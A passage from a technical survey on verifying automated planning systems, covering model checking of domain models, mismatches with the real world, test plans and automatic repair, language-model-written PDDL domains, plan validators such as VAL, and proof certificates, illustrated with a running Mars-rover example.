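Shrinah and Eder present a proof that their method returns only valid counterexamples and returns one whenever one exists. The part that matters most for safety holds: if the check finds no counterexample for a goal, every plan that stops on reaching that goal meets the requirement. But the proof does not establish that every counterexample is valid by their own definition, because stopping at the goal removes unnecessary actions after it but not before it.

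Suppose the faulty rover's goal is to be at site 2. The check can return the plan "deploy arm, release brake, drive to site 2". The rover would get there without deploying the arm, so the plan is redundant and the counterexample is invalid.

A planner can break the requirement even when its plans contain no unnecessary actions. Suppose operators first request an inspection of the arm, with the goal "arm deployed". From the usual start, the only plan without unnecessary actions is to deploy the arm, which is safe. The corresponding plan for reaching site 2 is to release the brake and drive, which is also safe from the usual start. But if the operators request the inspection and then the drive, the second problem starts with the arm out. The planner can return the same two actions, which now break the requirement because the arm is out during the drive.

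A check without a goal finds this error immediately, because two plans carried out in succession form a single run. If the check finds no errors, the result covers every goal and sequence of goals from that starting state, as long as the machine behaves as the model predicts. A goal-constrained result covers only one starting state and one goal. Shrinah and Eder accept this limit and expect many applications to have few enough kinds of goal for engineers to repeat the check for each one. But even the small rover has 1,023 possible goals of the form "sample these sites", and every completed plan leaves it in a new starting state.

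The Cave Diving result also depends on what the goal includes. If the goal included only the photograph, the planner could return the plan with two tanks, and the diver would drown. Shrinah and Eder call such plans illegal because they leave out the safety part of the goal, but the domain model doesn't prevent anyone from posing that problem.

The objection to checking without a goal is strongest when a requirement depends on how the plan ends. To rule out drowning for every goal, the designers would need a precondition on each swim that counted the tanks required to get back, and a mistake in it could block safe dives. For an interlock such as the rover's brake and arm, the model can enforce the requirement whatever the goal, so a check without a goal gives a stronger result with less effort. Engineers can run that check first and, if it finds a counterexample, add the goals they expect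 to use and see whether the counterexample extends to a plan. Failure to extend it for one goal is a weak reason to leave the model unchanged.

### What a clean result assumes

Pecheur notes that model checking is sometimes called a falsification method, a way to prove systems wrong rather than right. Engineers can trace a reported error to the design or to its translation into the checker's language, but if the checker reports nothing, the translation may have lost the error. Shrinah and Eder's result for Cave Diving holds only if their translation from PDDL into Promela was correct, which they left to verify in later work. Pecheur also warns that a property proved for a system of four components may fail for five. If engineers add an eleventh site to the rover's map, they have to run the check again unless they have an argument that covers any number of sites.

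If a complete search finds no violation and the translation is correct, every plan the model allows for the covered start states and goals satisfies the formula. The formula may still fail to express what the engineers meant, or hold for a reason they did not intend. Suppose someone adds a precondition to the drive action and types "arm deployed" instead of "arm stowed". Driving now requires the brake to be off and the arm to be deployed, a combination the other actions never allow. The rover can therefore never drive, so the requirement that it never drive with its arm deployed is satisfied.

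To catch this, the engineers can have the checker try to prove that the rover never drives. If it finds no counterexample, the model is wrong. Khatib and colleagues proposed using UPPAAL in a similar way, to find inconsistencies by checking whether the model can reach each of its activities. Running such a query for every action would also have exposed the earlier mistake that made sampling impossible.

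The result applies to the planner's output only if the planner is sound. A goal-constrained result also requires the planner to stop when it reaches the goal, and Shrinah and Eder further limit their claim to planners that never return redundant plans. Many planners do not guarantee this, because they are designed to find a plan quickly and may leave in unnecessary actions.

Even a correct model and a sound planner do not guarantee that the system will find a plan in time. To check the whole system formally, engineers would have to model the engine and its data structures as well as the domain. Pecheur considered this laborious and error-prone, and the size of the data structures would severely limit how many states the checker could cover. He suggested running the real engine inside a test program that explores scenarios as systematically as a model checker does. This avoids errors in translating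 the engine into a model, but it is so much slower that engineers would have to limit it to a few typical missions.

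## Whether the domain model matches the world

A proof about a domain model assumes the model's rules and numbers are true, so it cannot show that they are. Suppose four sites, numbered 5 to 8, form a loop, and in the model each drive from one site to the next uses 10 battery levels. The ground is sand, and each drive actually uses 14. The rover is at site 5 with its battery at level 54, and its goal is to sample sites 6, 7 and 8 and return. In the model, the four drives use 40 levels, so the planner produces a plan with no recharge.

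The engineers also require that the rover never starts a drive it cannot finish. A model checker proves this for every plan, because the drive action requires at least as much charge as it uses. The plan passes its own check too, with 14 levels to spare:

| Battery level | Start | At site 6 | At site 7 | At site 8 | Back at site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | 54 | 44 | 34 | 24 | 14 |
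| On sand | 54 | 40 | 26 | 12 | not reached |

At site 8 the rover has 12 battery levels left. The model requires 10 for the drive home, so the rover would pass even a check immediately before departure. Its battery runs out six sevenths of the way back, between two sites, in a state the model does not contain.

The proof is correct, but it would also hold if the model subtracted 1 or 14 for each drive, because it depends only on the amount a drive requires matching the amount the model subtracts. The planner and the checkers all read this number from the same file, so their results agree whether or not the number is right. Evidence about the number has to come from people who know the machine or from the machine itself.

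### Review by people who know the machine

In the workshop proceedings that Fox and colleagues edited, Cichy, Chien and colleagues describe in detail how they reviewed the model for a planner they put on the Earth Observer 1 satellite. For each new kind of goal, they extracted constraints from the satellite's operating procedures. For example, an imaging instrument called Hyperion could not stay on for more than 19 minutes because of heat. They also read the list of fault monitors, reasoning that acceptable operations should never trigger one. Engineers and operators with three years' experience of the satellite then reviewed each version of the model. Specialists in each subsystem listed the ways the software could endanger the satellite, and the team added safeguards against each.

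An example printed in the paper shows how an error can survive such a review. According to the text and the comments in the model, Hyperion's cover must be open during a calibration, but the condition itself requires it to be closed. This may be only a slip in the printed example, but a reviewer who read only the plain-language comment would have approved it. The team also used a program to generate some of the executive's checks from the planner's model. In the example, it copied "closed" into this second layer, so comparing the two layers would not have revealed the error.

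The Remote Agent's testers took a similar risk with their English translation of a formal specification. Somebody still has to compare the English with the code, and repeat the comparison when the constraints change. Frank (2013), in *The challenges of verification and validation of automated planning systems*, points out that the constraints on a space mission come from many sources and change as the mission develops.

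Reviewers can correct only the errors they recognize. An engineer who had driven the rover only on rock would probably accept the figure of 10, but one who had driven it on sand would question it.

### Test plans and automatic repair

Engineers often know from trials or past operations whether a particular plan works. Each such plan can test the model, which must accept a valid plan and reject an invalid one at the right action. For the rover, "deploy arm, release brake" must fail at the second action. The faulty model that lacks "arm stowed" on the release-brake line accepts both actions, so it fails the test.

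Test plans can also narrow down a number in the model. Suppose the rover once ran flat on a sandy drive that it started with 12 levels of charge, and once completed the same drive after starting with 15. The drive then uses more than 12 levels and at most 15. A model that sets the figure at 10 is wrong, because the failed drive would be valid under it.

When a model fails a test, a program can search for a repair. Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023), in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, start from a plan known to be valid and search for the best set of changes that makes the model accept it. Their program repaired all but one of the flawed domains in its benchmark set within a second. *Told You That Will Not Work*, by Lin, Grastien and colleagues, also uses plans known to be infeasible. The method runs all the tests and lists, for each failure, the changes to preconditions and effects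 that could resolve it. It then applies the smallest set of changes that deals with every failure, and repeats the process until all the tests pass.

A repair that makes the fewest changes can still be wrong. In the earlier example, the model wrongly requires the brake to be off for sampling, so it rejects the last action of the valid plan "release brake, drive to site 4, set brake, deploy arm, sample". Deleting the false precondition fixes this with one change, but so does adding "brake off" to the effects of "deploy arm", which produces a model in which the rover can deploy its arm and drive away. The engineers can rule out the second repair with an invalid test plan, "deploy arm, drive", which must fail at the drive. Without that test, the program has no basis for choosing between the two repairs.

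A domain model can satisfy all its test plans while more than half of its errors remain. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, used 12 competition domains in which random preconditions and effects had been added or removed, so the true corrections were known. The symbolic method passes every test by construction, but only 69% of the changes it proposed were true corrections, and it found only 41% of the corrections needed.

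They also gave the task to language models, which can use the names of actions and facts as clues to what the modeller meant. The best, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87 on F1, which combines the two percentages, while the symbolic method scored 0.49. But GLM 5.2's repairs passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in one domain. When the prompt included the test plans, the best pass rate was 92%. A program can run the tests on any repair a language model proposes, so engineers can discard the failures and review the rest. Neither method as tested would have changed the rover's 10 to 14, because both change only conditions and effects, not quantities.

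### Comparison with a simulator or with telemetry

A more direct check compares the model's predictions with what happens. Cichy, Chien and colleagues gave their planner past science requests and compared its command sequences with those the ground team had sent. If two commands came in a different order, the model might be missing a constraint. They also compared predicted telemetry with what the satellite had returned, and replayed the observed onboard effects through their software. The model stabilized after several rounds. The developers of the planner for NASA's Perseverance rover likewise drew on past Mars plans.

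Simulators allow many more comparisons, but only an independent one can expose a false constraint. On most of the Earth Observer 1 test machines, the simulator checked the planner's activities against the constraints in the planner's own model, so it would have missed an error in those constraints. The machines closest to the real satellite ran a simulator that was independent of the planning software and covered systems and resources missing from the planner's model. Frank describes a modelling environment that automates the comparison by generating simulations to evaluate plans and looking for modelling errors in the output. His group tried it on a small subset of the flight software for LADEE, a lunar orbiter.

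A rover simulator would help with the sand only if its designers had modelled or measured how wheels behave on loose ground. If they took the figure of 10 levels per drive from the planner's documentation, the simulator would reproduce that figure every time. Telemetry avoids this problem because it would show the battery at 40 after the first drive in the example, where the model predicts 44. However, telemetry covers only the conditions the machine has met, so a hundred drives on rock at 10 levels each would give no information about sand.

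### Changing a plan's timings and quantities

Engineers can also ask how wrong the model can be before a plan stops working. Fox, Howey and Long did this with VAL, a program that checks a plan against a domain model. They moved the time of each action by a small random amount, checked the altered plan, and repeated the process, 1,000 times by default. They call this juddering the plan. The result is the proportion of altered plans that still work and a list of the actions at which the others failed.

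One of their examples has nine actions that must coincide with the peaks and troughs of a machine's temperature. When the actions were shifted by up to 4 time units, only 122 of 1,000 altered plans worked. Any single action succeeded about 79% of the time, so all nine succeeded only about 12% of the time. VAL can also search for the largest shift at which a plan still works. For this example it found about 3.16 units, which matches the exact answer of √10.

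In another example, from a planning competition, a planner had packed its actions as tightly as the rules allowed. When the timing of the actions was shifted by up to 0.001 units, the plan worked in only 43% of runs. In many of the failures, the plane took off before a passenger had finished boarding. The plan was valid in the model, but no real crew could have kept to its timing.

Fox, Howey and Long also vary quantities, but only those that change continuously, such as the water level in a filling bath. They treat discrete changes as exact, so their method would not vary the fixed 10 levels that each of the rover's drives subtracts. Engineers could still vary that number themselves. The plan works as long as the four drives use no more than 54 levels in total, or 13.5 each on average, so it tolerates an average error of 3.5 levels per drive, which is less than the 4 that the sand adds.

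Random variation can hide an error of this kind. If each drive can independently use any whole number of levels from 6 to 14, there are 6,561 combinations, and the total exceeds 54 in only five. A test with 1,000 random variations might well find no failure. On sand, though, all four drives use 14 levels, and the plan fails every time. Where a common cause could affect several actions, engineers should vary the quantities for those actions together. Even then, the test shows only how large an error the plan can tolerate, and engineers still need measurements to find the actual error.

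### Models learned from observed runs

If the machine's records are good enough, engineers can derive the model from them. A learning program takes records of the state before and after each action and works out preconditions and effects that would explain them. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, distinguish this from repairing a flawed model.

Safe action model learning is a family of methods that guarantee that every plan made with the learned model will work when the machine carries it out. The program treats a fact as a precondition of an action if the fact held every time the machine performed that action in the records. These facts include the true preconditions, because the action could not have taken place without them. The learned effects are the changes that the program has seen. If an effect was never visible because the fact was already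 true each time, that fact is now a precondition, so the model still predicts the result correctly.

In its basic form, the guarantee requires that the records show the full state without errors, that each action has a single certain outcome, and that each action's preconditions are a plain list of facts. Extensions handle numerical conditions and effects. Other methods accept noisy or incomplete records, but generally without this guarantee.

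If nobody has ever driven the rover with its arm out, the learned drive action requires a stowed arm, although the hand-written one does not. But if site 9 has never been sampled, the learned action also requires site 9 to be unsampled, so the planner could not schedule any drive after sampling it. More records remove such accidental preconditions. Until then, the planner will find no plan for some goals that the rover could achieve.

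"Safe" here means that actions have their predicted effects, not that they meet the requirement. If an operator once drove with the arm out and nothing broke, the program drops "arm stowed" from the preconditions. If the state does not record the type of ground, the same drive from the same state can leave different battery levels on sand and on rock, which violates the assumption that each action has a single certain outcome. If all the recorded drives were on rock, the violation does not show up in the data.

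### Models written by language models

Language models can write a domain model from a prose description. An ordinary planner then uses that model to produce plans, so a single error in it can affect every plan, unlike an error in a plan that a language model writes directly. Most benchmarks compare the generated domain model with a human-written reference model.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, collected 103 domains. Their descriptions list the facts and actions but deliberately omit the preconditions and effects, which the language model has to infer. Of the 16 models tested, DeepSeek-R1 did best. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Agent2World*, used the same benchmark with GPT-4.1 mini and added software agents that search the web, write tests for the domain and try out tasks in it. Each score is out of 100, and F1 measures agreement with the reference model's preconditions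 and effects:

| System | Output parses | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first attempt | 72.3 | 57.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, three corrections | 89.1 | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, three corrections | 78.2 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Agent2World | 93.1 | 63.7 | 68.2 |

The averages appear to include a zero for each output that does not parse. If so, DeepSeek-R1's final score for preconditions would still be only about 73 among the domains that parsed. *Text2World* reports, from a manual check, that most errors were missing preconditions or effects.

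They also showed that two easier ways of judging a domain model, measuring its text similarity to a reference and asking a language model, are unreliable. Llama 3.1 70B produced text that was 84% similar to the reference domain models, but none of it parsed. When a language model judged whether the generated actions were right, its agreement with human judges was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

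F1 has a weakness of its own, because it can penalise a domain that expresses the same behaviour in a different way. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, therefore compared behaviour. They generated plans with both models, checked each plan against the other model and averaged two proportions:

score = ½ × (share of reference plans valid in the new model + share of new plans valid in the reference model)

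If the rover model omits the precondition "arm stowed" from the release-brake action, the first share is 100%, because removing a precondition never invalidates a plan. The error lowers only the second share. If 40 of 100 plans from the faulty model release the brake with the arm out, the second share is 60%, and the score, which is the average of the two shares, is 80%.

Oswald and colleagues ran 20 trials on each of eight domains. Without feedback, GPT-5 mini reached a perfect score in 17 of the 160 trials. Feedback derived from the reference domain model, such as known valid plans that the generated domain model rejected, raised this to as many as 35. The highest count for any language model was 46, from GPT-5 nano. Even a perfect score does not prove that the two domain models are equivalent, because it is based on five problems per domain with at most 100 reference plans each.

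*SPAR* (2025) evaluates generated domains for aerial robots. Planners could solve 95% of the problems using these domains, but the researchers considered this insufficient, so they also tested reference plans in the generated domains and generated plans in the reference domains. The reference plans worked more often, which suggests that the generated domains were too permissive. For safety, this is worse than being too restrictive, because planners can still solve the problems when a domain omits a precondition, and may even solve more of them.

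Newer language models probably do better than these. In Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher's repair task, GPT-4o from 2024 had an F1 score of 0.38, less than half of GLM 5.2's score in 2026. But a project that needs a new domain model normally has no reference to compare it with. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) distinguishes between accepted and correct problem files, which contain the starting state and goal. Its system accepts a file if it parses, fits the domain, yields a valid plan and is approved by a language model acting as critic. The researchers compare the file with a reference only afterwards, to measure how many accepted files are also correct. Outside a benchmark, engineers would have to use reviews, test plans and measurements to check whether an accepted file is correct, as they would for a model written by hand.

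### Margins and a limited operating range

Checks of this kind are never finished, because the sand might be deeper at the next site, or the model's state might omit something nobody has thought of. Engineers can still reach a useful conclusion if they change what the model has to represent correctly.

Suppose they measure many drives on the sand at sites 5 to 8, find none that uses more than 14 levels of charge, and put 16 in the model. They now have to show only that a drive uses at most 16 levels, not exactly how many it uses. If no drive uses more than 16, the proof about the model carries over to the real battery. The rover starts with the charge the model assumes, and each drive uses no more than the model subtracts, so the real charge never falls below the predicted charge. The rover can therefore finish every drive that the model allows. For the loop of four sites, the model now predicts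 a need for 64 levels, and the planner inserts a recharge.

Adding a margin leaves fewer valid plans. From a full battery at level 99, the rover could make nine drives at 10 levels each but only six at 16. The argument also holds only because extra charge does no harm. Fox, Howey and Long give the example of a generator that has to be refuelled while it runs. The tank overflows if refuelling starts too early, and the generator runs dry if it starts too late. A margin there has to allow for error in both directions, and too large a margin would leave no valid plan.

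Limiting the operating range reduces what engineers have to measure. For example, the planner can keep to the 19-minute limit on Hyperion without a model of how the instrument heats up. The rover's engineers could restrict it to sites where they have tested the ground, and to the slopes and temperatures covered by those tests. Within those limits, evidence supports the figure of 16. The rover also needs a way to detect when it has left the range.

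Margins cover errors in quantities that the model already contains. They do not help if a buried rock can stop the rover however much charge it has, and they shrink as the wheels wear. The engineers can watch for wear by comparing the charge each drive uses with the 14 levels they measured as well as with the 16 in the model. A drive that uses 15 levels still satisfies the assumption behind the proof, but it is the first sign that the measurements are out of date.

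## Checking each plan instead of the planner

Even when the domain model is right, a bug in the planner can produce an incorrect plan. Planners are large programs with many shortcuts to speed up the search, which makes them hard to prove correct. Engineers can leave the planner unverified and have a much simpler program, a plan validator, check each plan before the machine carries it out.

### Stepping through a plan

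A validator does not search. It begins in the starting state and takes the actions in order. For each one it checks the preconditions and computes the next state, and at the end it checks the goal. Suppose the rover has to sample site 4 and return to site 1, and each drive uses 30 battery levels. The planner returns eight actions:

| Action | Preconditions checked | Site | Brake | Arm | Battery | Site 4 sampled |
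|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 | on | stowed | 80 | no |
| Release brake | arm stowed | 1 | off | stowed | 80 | no |
| Drive to site 4 | brake off, battery at least 30 | 4 | off | stowed | 50 | no |
| Set brake | none | 4 | on | stowed | 50 | no |
| Deploy arm | brake on | 4 | on | deployed | 50 | no |
| Sample | arm deployed | 4 | on | deployed | 50 | yes |
| Stow arm | none | 4 | on | stowed | 50 | yes |
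| Release brake | arm stowed | 4 | off | stowed | 50 | yes |
| Drive to site 1 | brake off, battery at least 30 | 1 | off | stowed | 20 | yes |

Every precondition holds and the last state satisfies the goal, so the plan is valid. If the planner had left out "stow arm", the validator would have reached the second "release brake" with the arm deployed, rejected the plan there and reported which precondition failed.

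The validator needed eight steps. The planner can choose from up to 15 actions at each step, counting the nine possible drives separately, which gives about 2.6 billion sequences of eight actions. Many of these break a precondition early, and a good planner avoids most of the others. In the worst case, though, search time grows exponentially with plan length, while checking time grows roughly linearly.

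Some plans are exponentially long. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of n discs from one rod to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The player has to move the n − 1 smaller discs out of the way before moving the largest, then move them all back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs. For 64 discs, a validator that checked a million moves a second would need about 585,000 years, although the problem's description fits on a page. This exception matters little for a rover, because a validator can check any plan short enough for the rover to carry out.

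### What a validator leaves to trust

The best-known validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox described in 2004. According to Cesta and colleagues, the International Planning Competitions have used it since 2002. VAL also handles plans whose actions take time. A timed action can have conditions that must hold at its start, at its end and throughout the period in between. VAL lists every moment at which an action starts or ends, checks the start and end conditions at those moments, and checks the other conditions between them.

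A plan is invalid if one action changes a fact at the same moment that another action requires it. Suppose the rover starts setting its brake at minute 22, finishes at minute 23, and starts to deploy its arm at minute 23. The brake comes on exactly when the arm needs it on, so the planner has to leave a gap between the two actions. VAL has a setting for the smallest permitted gap. If the setting is 0.01 minutes and the plan leaves 0.001, VAL rejects the plan.

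Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, object that this rejects plans that are otherwise valid. Their definition accepts any gap greater than zero, and their validator computes times as exact fractions. Their definition is cleaner, but VAL's error is the safer one, since no rover could keep to a gap of a thousandth of a minute.

They object mainly that VAL implements these rules in C++, which makes it hard to inspect for bugs, and a validator is useful largely because people can inspect it. They therefore defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every step of every proof. They then developed a validator and proved that its algorithm answers "valid Plan" exactly when a plan meets the definition. This extended work by Abdulaziz and Lammich, who in 2018 verified a validator for plans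 without durations.

Abdulaziz and Koller ran their validator and VAL on plans that two planners had produced for problem domains from the 2014 competition. Both validators gave the same verdict on every plan, so the comparison exposed no wrong verdict in VAL beyond the issue with its gap setting. The verified validator was always slower than VAL but never took more than a second. The formal work also drew attention to ambiguities in PDDL itself, such as what happens when a parameter can belong to either of two types. Because of these ambiguities, two validators without programming errors can give different verdicts on the same plan if their developers interpreted PDDL differently.

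The proof does not cover the parser, which reads the problem and the plan from a file. If the parser skipped a precondition, the validator would correctly check the plan against the wrong problem. Engineers also have to trust the definition of a valid plan, Isabelle's kernel, and the tool that turns the verified definitions into a running program.

Checkers sometimes contain errors. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write verified checkers for the answers of SAT solvers and similar programs. In the process, he found three existing proof checkers that could accept a false proof, and defects in five solvers. Four could report that a problem had no solution when it had one. The fifth produced valid proofs about a problem other than its input. A parsing error in a plan validator could similarly lead it to check a plan against the wrong problem.

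One of his own checkers also had a gap. Its correctness proof did not at first cover the code that announced the verdict, so a version with the "accept" and "reject" exits swapped still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every proof it should have rejected. Philipp found this by deliberately putting faults into the program. The rover's engineers can likewise test their validator with plans they know to be invalid, even if the validator comes with a proof.

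In their lecture slides *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert point out that a verifier could have its own verifier, and so on without end, so people have to trust something at some point. A validator lets them trust a short program that does a simple task instead of having to trust a planner.

### Plans that carry a proof

A validator leaves nothing behind except its verdict. *Proof-Carrying Plans* describes a way to attach the evidence to the plan. It treats a plan as a function from states to states, and writes

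Γ ⊢ {P} ⇝ {Q} | f

to mean that, given the action descriptions Γ, the plan f leads from a state that satisfies P to a state that satisfies Q. For the rover, "release brake" leads from {arm stowed} to {arm stowed, brake off}. Two actions can follow one another only if the facts that hold after the first include those the second requires. A further rule carries over any fact that an action does not mention, so "release brake" needs no line to say that site 4 is still unsampled.

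The researchers implemented this in Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. P and Q form the function's type, so a plan that includes driving with the brake on fails to compile, just as an ordinary program does when it adds a number to a word. A library automatically translates PDDL models and plans into Agda. The researchers also proved that the rules of their logic agree with the usual meaning of planning actions.

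In Agda the checked plan is already a program, so engineers can extract an executable version and load it onto a robot. With an ordinary validator, another program normally converts the approved plan into commands, and an error in that step would go unnoticed. Engineers still have to trust Agda, the extraction and the translation from PDDL. The logic also handles only yes/no facts and statements that two objects are the same or different, so it would need an extension to cover the rover's battery levels and timed drives.

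### Schedules with flexible timing

Plans for real machines often leave some times open, because nobody knows exactly how long an action such as a drive will take. One flexible plan therefore represents many possible executions, and stepping through one provides little information about the others.

Cesta and colleagues use a model checker to check plans with fixed times from MrSPOCK, the Mars Express planner. They translate the planning model and the plan into automata with clocks. One set describes what the spacecraft can do, and another steps through the commands in the plan. An observer automaton moves to a failure state if a command does not match the spacecraft's behaviour, or if two activities break a constraint between them, for example if maintenance is scheduled away from the highest point of the orbit. The plan passes if the model checker shows that the observer can never reach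 its failure state.

The tests used plans that covered one to ten days and contained 45 to 335 tasks. UPPAAL was faster than NuSMV, a model checker that has to simulate clocks with ordinary variables. MrSPOCK's three-month plans are about nine times as long as the longest plan tested.

For flexible plans, which Cesta and colleagues only outline, each fixed time becomes a variable with a lower and an upper limit. The result then depends on what the engineers ask. Suppose the rover may leave site 1 at any time from minute 0 to minute 10, the drive takes 18 to 25 minutes depending on the ground, and the rover must arrive by minute 30 for a radio contact:

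| Question | Departure from 0 to 10 | Departure from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Does some execution succeed? | Yes: leave at 0, arrive at 18 | Yes |
| Does every execution succeed? | No: leave at 10, arrive at 35 | Yes: the latest arrival is at 30 |

Cesta and colleagues propose a question of the first kind to check whether a plan can be carried out at all. Their example of the second kind requires a science task to finish safely whatever its start time. The first kind is too weak for safety because it relies on a favourable drive. The second can be too strict because the rover's software chooses when to leave and could leave by minute 5. Engineers want to know whether the software can choose the times it controls so that the plan works for all the times it does not control. Planning researchers call this property controllability.

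Checking now takes more than a single pass. In whole minutes, the drive above has 11 possible departure times and 8 possible durations, so it has 88 possible executions. Ten such drives would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. A model checker with clocks handles whole ranges of times at once, as symbolic model checking handles sets of states, but the check can still require a lot of computation. The advantage of checking over searching shrinks as a plan leaves more freedom.

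### Evidence that no plan exists

A planner can also report that a problem has no solution. If the report is false, the operators may give up a goal they could have achieved, or spend days looking for an error in the model. There is no plan to check, and confirming the report by brute force would require exploring every state the rover can reach.

In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) had a planner produce a certificate that no plan exists. The certificate describes an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains the starting state and that no action leads out of. A separate program checks these two properties and checks that the set contains no goal state, which means that the machine can never reach the goal.

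The faulty rover model in which sampling requires the brake off gives a small example. The goal is a sample from site 4, and this set will do:

*The brake is on or the arm is stowed, and site 4 is unsampled.*

The rover starts in the set, and no state in the set satisfies the goal. In this model the "sample" action needs the brake off and the arm deployed, and no state in the set has both. The other actions keep the first condition true and don't take a sample. Two short conditions therefore cover 393 million states. They also show that giving the planner more time would not help, so the engineers should look at the model.

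Such a set exists for every unsolvable problem, because the reachable states always form one. The program can check a certificate in time polynomial in the certificate's size, but that size can be exponential in the size of the problem. This is probably unavoidable, because if every unsolvable problem had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be the same, which most computer scientists do not believe. In experiments, Eriksson and colleagues found the extra work for the planner tolerable and the check feasible in practice. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends certification to problems with timed actions.

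### Evidence that a plan is the cheapest

Some planners come with a guarantee that no other plan would use less of a given resource, such as time or battery charge. A plan that uses more than necessary can still be safe, but operators may rely on the guarantee, for example when they decide that a site is out of reach on the remaining charge. A validator can confirm how much a plan uses, but not that every alternative uses at least as much.

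Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, extend the idea of a closed set from states to pairs of a state and the cost spent to reach it. Suppose every rover action costs 1, and the planner claims that its five-action plan to sample site 4 is the cheapest. Ignoring the battery and the other sites, a table can give the fewest actions still needed:

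| State | Actions still needed |
|---|---|
| Site 4 sampled | 0 |
| At site 4, brake on, arm deployed | 1 |
| At site 4, brake on, arm stowed | 2 |
| At site 4, brake off, arm stowed | 3 |
| Elsewhere, brake off, arm stowed | 4 |
| Elsewhere, brake on, arm stowed | 5 |
| Elsewhere, brake on, arm deployed | 6 |

Each action adds 1 to the cost and lowers the number in the table by at most 1, so the sum of the two never falls. The sum starts at 5, because the cost is 0 and the table gives 5. In a goal state the table gives 0, so the cost must be at least 5. The rover has therefore taken at least five actions, and no four-action plan exists. Adding the battery to the model can only rule out plans, so the bound also holds for the full model.

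Planners already use tables of this kind, called pattern databases, to guide their search. Dold and colleagues show how A*, the usual search algorithm for finding optimal plans, can write such an argument to a file as it runs. The file consists of pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over variables that can be 0 or 1. The rover's invariant, for instance, becomes "brake on + arm stowed ≥ 1". A general-purpose proof checker, VeriPB, then checks each derivation. A bug in the search may prevent the planner from producing a valid proof, but it cannot make a false claim pass, because the checker relies only on its own rules.

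They argue from the structure of the algorithm that logging multiplies the running time by at most a constant factor, but they don't measure running times or file sizes. The file can still be very large, because the planner logs a constraint for each state it expands and more for the actions available there. The rover's state is written as 31 yes/no variables, so each state's constraint has 32 terms. At six characters a term, a search that expanded 10 million states would write about 2 gigabytes of these constraints for a five-line plan, not counting those for actions.

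Experience outside planning suggests that the overhead of logging and checking proofs can be reduced. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues report that ordinary SAT solvers do both with very little overhead. But they describe most earlier pseudo-Boolean work as proof of concept, far short of the performance that real applications need, and present a faster set of pseudo-Boolean tools.

*Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in an archive of proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle, formalises the paper's argument that a completed A* run yields a valid certificate. Its author used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash for the first part, steering them interactively, and Claude Fable 5 for the rest, which needed little interaction. Isabelle checks the proofs, so readers don't have to trust the language models, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statements match the paper.

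### Verifying the planner's own code

Developers can also try to prove the planner correct once, rather than check each plan. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) does this in Isabelle/HOL for a planner that works like bounded model checking. The planner's formula describes reaching a state that meets the goal, rather than one that breaks a requirement, so any solution gives a plan.

A proof about the planner's code covers every plan it could produce, before anyone poses a problem. It can also show that, given enough time, the planner will find a plan whenever one exists within the length limit, which checking individual plans cannot show. Such proofs can be useful even for textbook methods. *Proof-Carrying Plans* cites work in which formalising well-understood planning algorithms showed that they could produce incorrect plans.

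The difficulty with verifying the planner itself is speed. Abdulaziz and Koller note that verified code is usually orders of magnitude slower than unverified code, because developers cannot easily prove all the optimisations correct. This matters little for a validator, since even a slow one finishes in about a second. But a planner that becomes a hundred times slower will more often run out of time, so verification would prevent incorrect plans but leave more problems without any plan. Developers would also have to revise the proof whenever they improved the search.

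One compromise is to prove only part of the planner correct. *LeanPlan* (2026) has a language model write a heuristic, which estimates the remaining cost, and a proof that the estimate is never too high. A* needs this property to guarantee that it finds the lowest-cost plan. For most projects whose main concern is incorrect plans, a fast, unverified planner with a verified validator is still the better choice, because the proof then covers the validator, which is smaller than the planner and changes less often.

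### Errors that planner and validator share

All of these methods compare an answer with a domain model. If the model is wrong, they can all approve an unsafe plan. Take the model in which "release brake" lacks the precondition "arm stowed", and the plan that drives with the arm out:

| Action | Validator with the faulty model | Separate rule: arm stowed during every drive |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy arm | brake on: pass | |
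| Release brake | no precondition: pass | |
| Drive to site 4 | brake off, enough battery: pass | arm deployed: **fail** |
| Sample | arm deployed: pass | |

A formally verified validator would give the same four passes, and the plan would also compile in Agda. The separate rule catches the error because its author took it from the engineers' requirement, not from the model. The Remote Agent's testers automated their plan checks on the same principle.

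A separate rule can still depend on the model, because the validator uses the model's effects to work out whether the arm is deployed, and those effects can be wrong too. Suppose the model wrongly lists stowing the arm as an effect of setting the brake. The planner can then return "deploy arm, sample, set brake, release brake, drive to site 4". The validator computes that the arm is stowed when the drive begins, so the plan passes both the precondition checks and the separate rule, but the real rover drives with its arm out.

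The engineers can close this gap by stating the rule in terms of commands: *after every "deploy arm", there must be a "stow arm" before the next drive.* A program can check this rule without using any of the model's effects, provided it knows the arm's position at the start. The check rejects both unsafe plans above. Few requirements are this easy to restate as rules about commands. To check a requirement about battery charge, the program needs figures for how much charge each action uses, so the engineers have to write or measure a second set.

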